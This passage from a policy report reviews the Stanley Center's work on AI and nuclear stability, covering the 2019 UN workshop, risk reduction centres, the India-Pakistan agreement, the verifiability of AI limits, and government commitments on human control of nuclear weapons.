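The false-alarm example partly supports this view. AI that made false alarms much rarer would make each remaining alarm more informative. Engineers can count false alarms in peacetime, but not the real attacks a system would miss, and they can't know how it would behave when an enemy was trying to deceive it. The roundtable is pessimistic overall, at least for the short to medium term, and Trinkunas and Lin present the hopeful case as devil's advocates.

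Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that putting AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The department is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI to support military operations in Iran. AI may therefore influence a nuclear decision long before anyone installs it in a launch system, by shaping how leaders understand the conventional war that comes first.

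Scharre and Depp also welcome China's public agreement with the United States, in November 2024, that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin describe this as an agreement to exclude AI from nuclear command and control, which overstates it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes it more narrowly as meaning that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. Trinkunas says in the podcast that AI is already used at every stage before the final decision. A president could therefore keep full control of the launch order and still act on an AI system's mistaken warning.

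### The Center's output on AI since 2020

The Stanley Center appears to have published little or nothing on AI since 2020. A web search found no later report, and the Stanley Center's nuclear weapons page mentions emerging technologies in passing but not AI. The search did not cover the Stanley Center's full publications list or news archive, which may contain shorter pieces. The reports featured on the nuclear page are about the centres the United States and Russia use to exchange notifications, and an agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

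In September 2022 the Center worked with Wilton Park, a British conference organiser, and King's College London on a three-day meeting about emerging technologies and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The programme, Wilton Park's *Emerging technologies and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2022), lists possible benefits for arms control and disarmament as well as risks. The Center also joined the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management for a session on digital technology in nuclear security, according to CSIS's *Workshop on Emerging Digital Technologies for Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security*.

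Scharre's paper and *Three Tweets to Midnight* both came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither covers the kind of AI that can now draft an intelligence summary or recommend a response in a crisis.

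## Its part in the international governance of military AI

The Stanley Center contributed most directly to the multilateral governance of military AI through a 2019 workshop at the United Nations, for which Scharre wrote his paper. Multilateral governance means the rules, norms and practices that many states agree on, often through the UN.

Such agreements differ in how firmly they commit a government. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it. A political declaration is a public promise without legal force. A confidence-building measure is a practical step, such as giving notice of a missile test, that helps rivals avoid misreading each other. It can be part of a treaty or voluntary. A multistakeholder discussion includes companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. It commits nobody to anything, though governments may draw on it in later negotiations.

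A private foundation can't sign treaties or declarations. It can host discussions and commission research on confidence-building measures, and the Center has done both.

### The 2019 workshop

In August 2019 the Center held a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in New York with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The Swiss government paid for the project. Experts from member states, industry, academia and research institutions took part. Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center wrote a summary, which UNODA published with the discussion papers in June 2020 as *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*. The summary doesn't name the participants, so readers can't tell which governments or companies held which views.

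The organisers included companies because private firms and universities develop most AI, largely for civilian purposes, and armed forces then adapt it. Governments own the warheads they negotiate over, but the firms that build AI systems hold much of the knowledge about what those systems can do and how they fail. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also argued in his 2018 disarmament agenda that talks between governments increasingly needed to be supplemented by dialogue with civil society and the private sector.

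The workshop's main finding was that the effects of military AI on international peace and security remained "to a large extent unclear". Nobody knew exactly where armed forces would use AI or for what, and this uncertainty made rules hard to design and people more afraid.

Participants still shared Scharre's worries about speed and untested systems, and noted that linking several AI systems could make faults in command and control harder to spot. They worried more about an arms race between states, in which governments might hide what they were doing, than about lone attackers, who could not use AI on a large scale. They also wanted more attention to possible benefits, such as better intelligence, cheaper logistics and less harm to civilians.

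They disagreed about whether existing international law could govern every military use of AI. They also debated whether an attacker could use AI effectively to corrupt command-and-control systems, including nuclear early warning.

On governance, they broadly agreed that no single approach would be enough. The summary lists three:

- self-regulation, which could include shared good practice in programming;
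- transparency and confidence-building measures, which could include governments announcing new AI-based military capabilities;
- agreements between governments.

They also recommended common terms, test protocols, and more training in international relations for engineers and in how AI works for officials. Their most concrete suggestion was to include the private sector in the committees that review new weapons. This could create a conflict of interest, since a company might help review a weapon it hoped to sell.

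None of this gave governments a text to adopt, but the workshop widened the subject beyond lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. States had been discussing those weapons since 2014, and participants thought that discussion of other military uses of AI was underdeveloped.

### American, Chinese and Russian papers

The organisers commissioned papers from three countries. In the American paper, Scharre favours better testing and human control rather than any attempt to ban military AI as a whole.

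The Chinese paper appeared under the name of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a non-governmental body in Beijing, although the introduction to the collection credits it to Wu Jinhuai. It predicts an "algorithm race" among AI powers and says they are unlikely to agree on controls while relations between them are poor. Even so, it says a legal framework for military AI is urgently needed. Much of the paper is a list of questions the framework would have to answer, such as who is responsible when an AI weapon causes unlawful damage. More than 40 sets of ethical guidelines for AI already existed, but a Chinese researcher quoted in the paper said that none covered more than 65 per cent of what the others proposed.

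Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian research organisation PIR Center, argues that countries that fall behind tend to look for another weapon that will frighten the leading country, such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement on conventional forces in Europe, states exchange data on their main weapons. Kozyulin suggests that they publish similar data on new uncrewed weapons and give notice of certain military activities.

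The introduction is by Jennifer Spindel, the former Accelerator who had planned a paper on cyberattacks and NC3. She returns to part of that subject, writing that a state might feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them if it thought a rival could use AI to interfere with its command and control. She also finds that all three papers oppose letting AI decide on a launch but describe its use for early warning as promising. This agreement among authors from three rival powers is encouraging, but none of them could commit a government to it.

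### Nuclear risk reduction centres

In its other line of work, the Stanley Center says it wants to adapt workable solutions from the past to an era of new technologies and worse political relations. It has commissioned papers on two such solutions. Neither paper is about AI, although the first mentions generative AI as a source of disinformation.

*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a link between two centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. One is in the US State Department and the other is in what is now the Russian defence ministry. When a treaty requires notice of, for example, a missile launch, staff at one centre send it to the other over a secure line in an agreed format. On the American side, staff on duty around the clock translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the agencies that need them.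 The two centres test the line every two hours. Senior officials don't have to approve each notice, because the agreement has in effect authorised it in advance.

The US centre also exchanges messages with more than 50 other partners. In 2022 it handled about 5,000 notifications, roughly two-fifths of them under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own New START notices that June. Both countries continued to use the line for missile launch notices.

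Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that heavy use of the line does not prove that the centres prevent wars, and they rely mainly on two episodes. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on higher alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995 Norway gave the Russian foreign ministry advance notice of a research rocket launch, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. When Russia's warning system detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases.

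The contrast is suggestive but not conclusive. Relations were fairly good in 2001, and Vladimir Putin was the first national leader to call President Bush after the attacks, so Moscow may not have needed much reassurance. Nobody knows why the Norwegian notice went missing, so sending it through the Russian centre might not have solved the problem.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov want Britain, France and China to set up centres too, so that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can exchange launch notices. The five would hold briefings on existing formats while they negotiated an agreement on missile launches, and would eventually share a technical platform. A special crisis message would trigger urgent communication inside the government that received it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect China to need persuading, because its government is not used to routine communications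 without constant supervision from above. They concede that the centres deal with misunderstandings but not with deliberate nuclear threats, such as Russia's during the war in Ukraine.

### The India-Pakistan agreement

In *Through the Sands of Time*, Akhtar and Neog (2024) examine a simpler measure, a three-article agreement that India and Pakistan signed on 31 December 1988. Each country promises not to attack the other's nuclear facilities or help anyone else to do so. Every 1 January, they exchange the coordinates of these facilities, which include reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material.

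Both governments had reasons to want it. Israel had bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Pakistan feared a similar attack. India feared that Pakistan might use its new American F-16 fighters against Indian reactors.

Akhtar and Neog report that India and Pakistan have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including during crises. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a University of Maryland paper, likewise finds that both have complied consistently in peace and conflict. But the lists are secret and the agreement doesn't provide for inspections, so the annual exchange doesn't show whether the lists are complete. Akhtar and Neog also wrote before the two countries fought again in May 2025.

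Other analysts have proposed extending the agreement to dams or adding exchanges of information about terrorist threats. Akhtar and Neog are wary of this, because they think the agreement has lasted by being narrow and modest. They would rather see other countries copy it, and suggest it as an example for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces attacked and occupied in 2022. It fits that case poorly, because it protects facilities "in the other country", and Russia occupies Zaporizhzhia and claims the region as its own. India and Pakistan also made their promise in peacetime.

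### A test case: reporting a faulty warning

A hypothetical case, which is not a proposal by the Center, shows what these older tools could do about AI. State A uses AI to help interpret data from its warning satellites. The system reports an attack, and A disperses its bombers and mobile missiles. Twenty minutes later, officers conclude that the warning was false. State B has seen the bombers take off and wants to know why. A sends B a message through a risk reduction centre.

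| What A's message says | Can B check it? |
|---|---|
| The message comes from A's government | Yes, provided that nobody has compromised the secure line |
| A's forces are returning to normal | Partly: satellites can see many aircraft and launchers, but not every change in readiness |
| A false warning caused the alert | No: B can't see A's data or software |
| The fault was in the AI | No: A's own engineers may not know yet |
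| A has switched off the faulty component | No |

The message could settle the most urgent question if B's leaders were inclined to believe it. It would give them an innocent explanation for what they had seen and tell them to look for bombers going home. But A would also have good reason to send it if it were preparing an attack and wanted B to relax. If A were equally likely to send the message in either situation, the words alone should not change B's mind. Visible steps, such as landing the bombers, would be more persuasive because an attacker would be reluctant to take them.

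A might also stay silent, because reporting the fault would reveal to a rival that its warning system has a weakness, and perhaps how to exploit it. In the worst case, A would not know that anything was wrong and so could not report it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin describes a 1979 incident in which a training tape got into a live American warning computer. The tape contained the kind of data a real attack would produce, so an AI system relying only on sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack.

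### Can anyone verify limits on AI?

Lin's main objection is to agreements that would limit AI in nuclear forces. He argues that earlier arms control worked because satellites could detect submarines under construction, missile silos and missile tests, whereas AI development happens indoors. Inspections would help little, because inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is actually running, and a determined government could disguise that code fairly easily. He concludes that any such agreement would be "fundamentally unverifiable". States would also have to give up useful technology without knowing whether their rivals had done the same.

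The India-Pakistan agreement has lasted for decades without inspections, but everyone would know if one country bombed the other's reactor. A state that broke a promise to keep AI out of its targeting software might never be caught.

Lin recommends that each state restrain itself instead. He thinks a use of AI in nuclear forces is less risky if:

- mistakes would do little harm;
- civilian industry is pursuing something similar;
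- people have time to review the output;
- they can check the output against clear facts;
- the rest of the system works without it;
- some independent safeguard can limit the damage if it fails.

Predictive maintenance does well on this list. Choosing targets in real time does badly.

Two later publications argue for practical measures short of a treaty, though neither is presented as a reply to Lin. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggests that nuclear-armed states tell one another which features of AI they find destabilising. Each state could also include AI failures in reviews of its own nuclear safeguards and set stricter safety standards for companies that supply its nuclear forces. None of these steps requires a government to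 inspect a rival's software.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) is a commentary on the Rome Declaration, which Nobel laureates and other experts adopted in July 2026. The declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The commentary takes the idea seriously but argues that states can start on confidence-building measures while they negotiate. It proposes voluntary exchanges about how each country keeps humans in control, notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and agreed procedures for communicating about AI-related incidents. It uses the Vienna Document as a model, as Kozyulin did seven years earlier.

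These proposals mostly avoid Lin's objection, and he would probably accept many of them. He welcomes informal talks among experts from nuclear powers and calls movement towards a common commitment on responsible military AI an important step. The measures are most useful against accidents and misunderstandings, when both sides want accurate information to get through. They do much less about his other worry, that a rival might secretly use AI to find submarines and prepare a disarming first strike, since an exercise notice would not reassure anyone about secret preparations.

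### What governments have done

Governments have mainly made promises about human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States then tried to include a similar line in its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which it wanted other countries to support. It dropped the line after officials from states without nuclear weapons objected. According to Su and colleagues, the officials feared that insisting on human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

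The statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and did not explain what human control meant in practice. Under the minimum standard in the European Leadership Network commentary, leaders must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question it, and have the authority and time to ignore it. Russia has been less forthcoming. The commander of its land-based nuclear missiles said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later.

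The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. UNODA held a series of dialogues on military AI, peace and security in 2025. UNODA had co-hosted the 2019 workshop with the Stanley Center, but this is not evidence that the workshop led to the dialogues.

In late 2025 the General Assembly also passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of building AI into NC3. More than a hundred states voted for it and fewer than ten against. The opponents included the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons.
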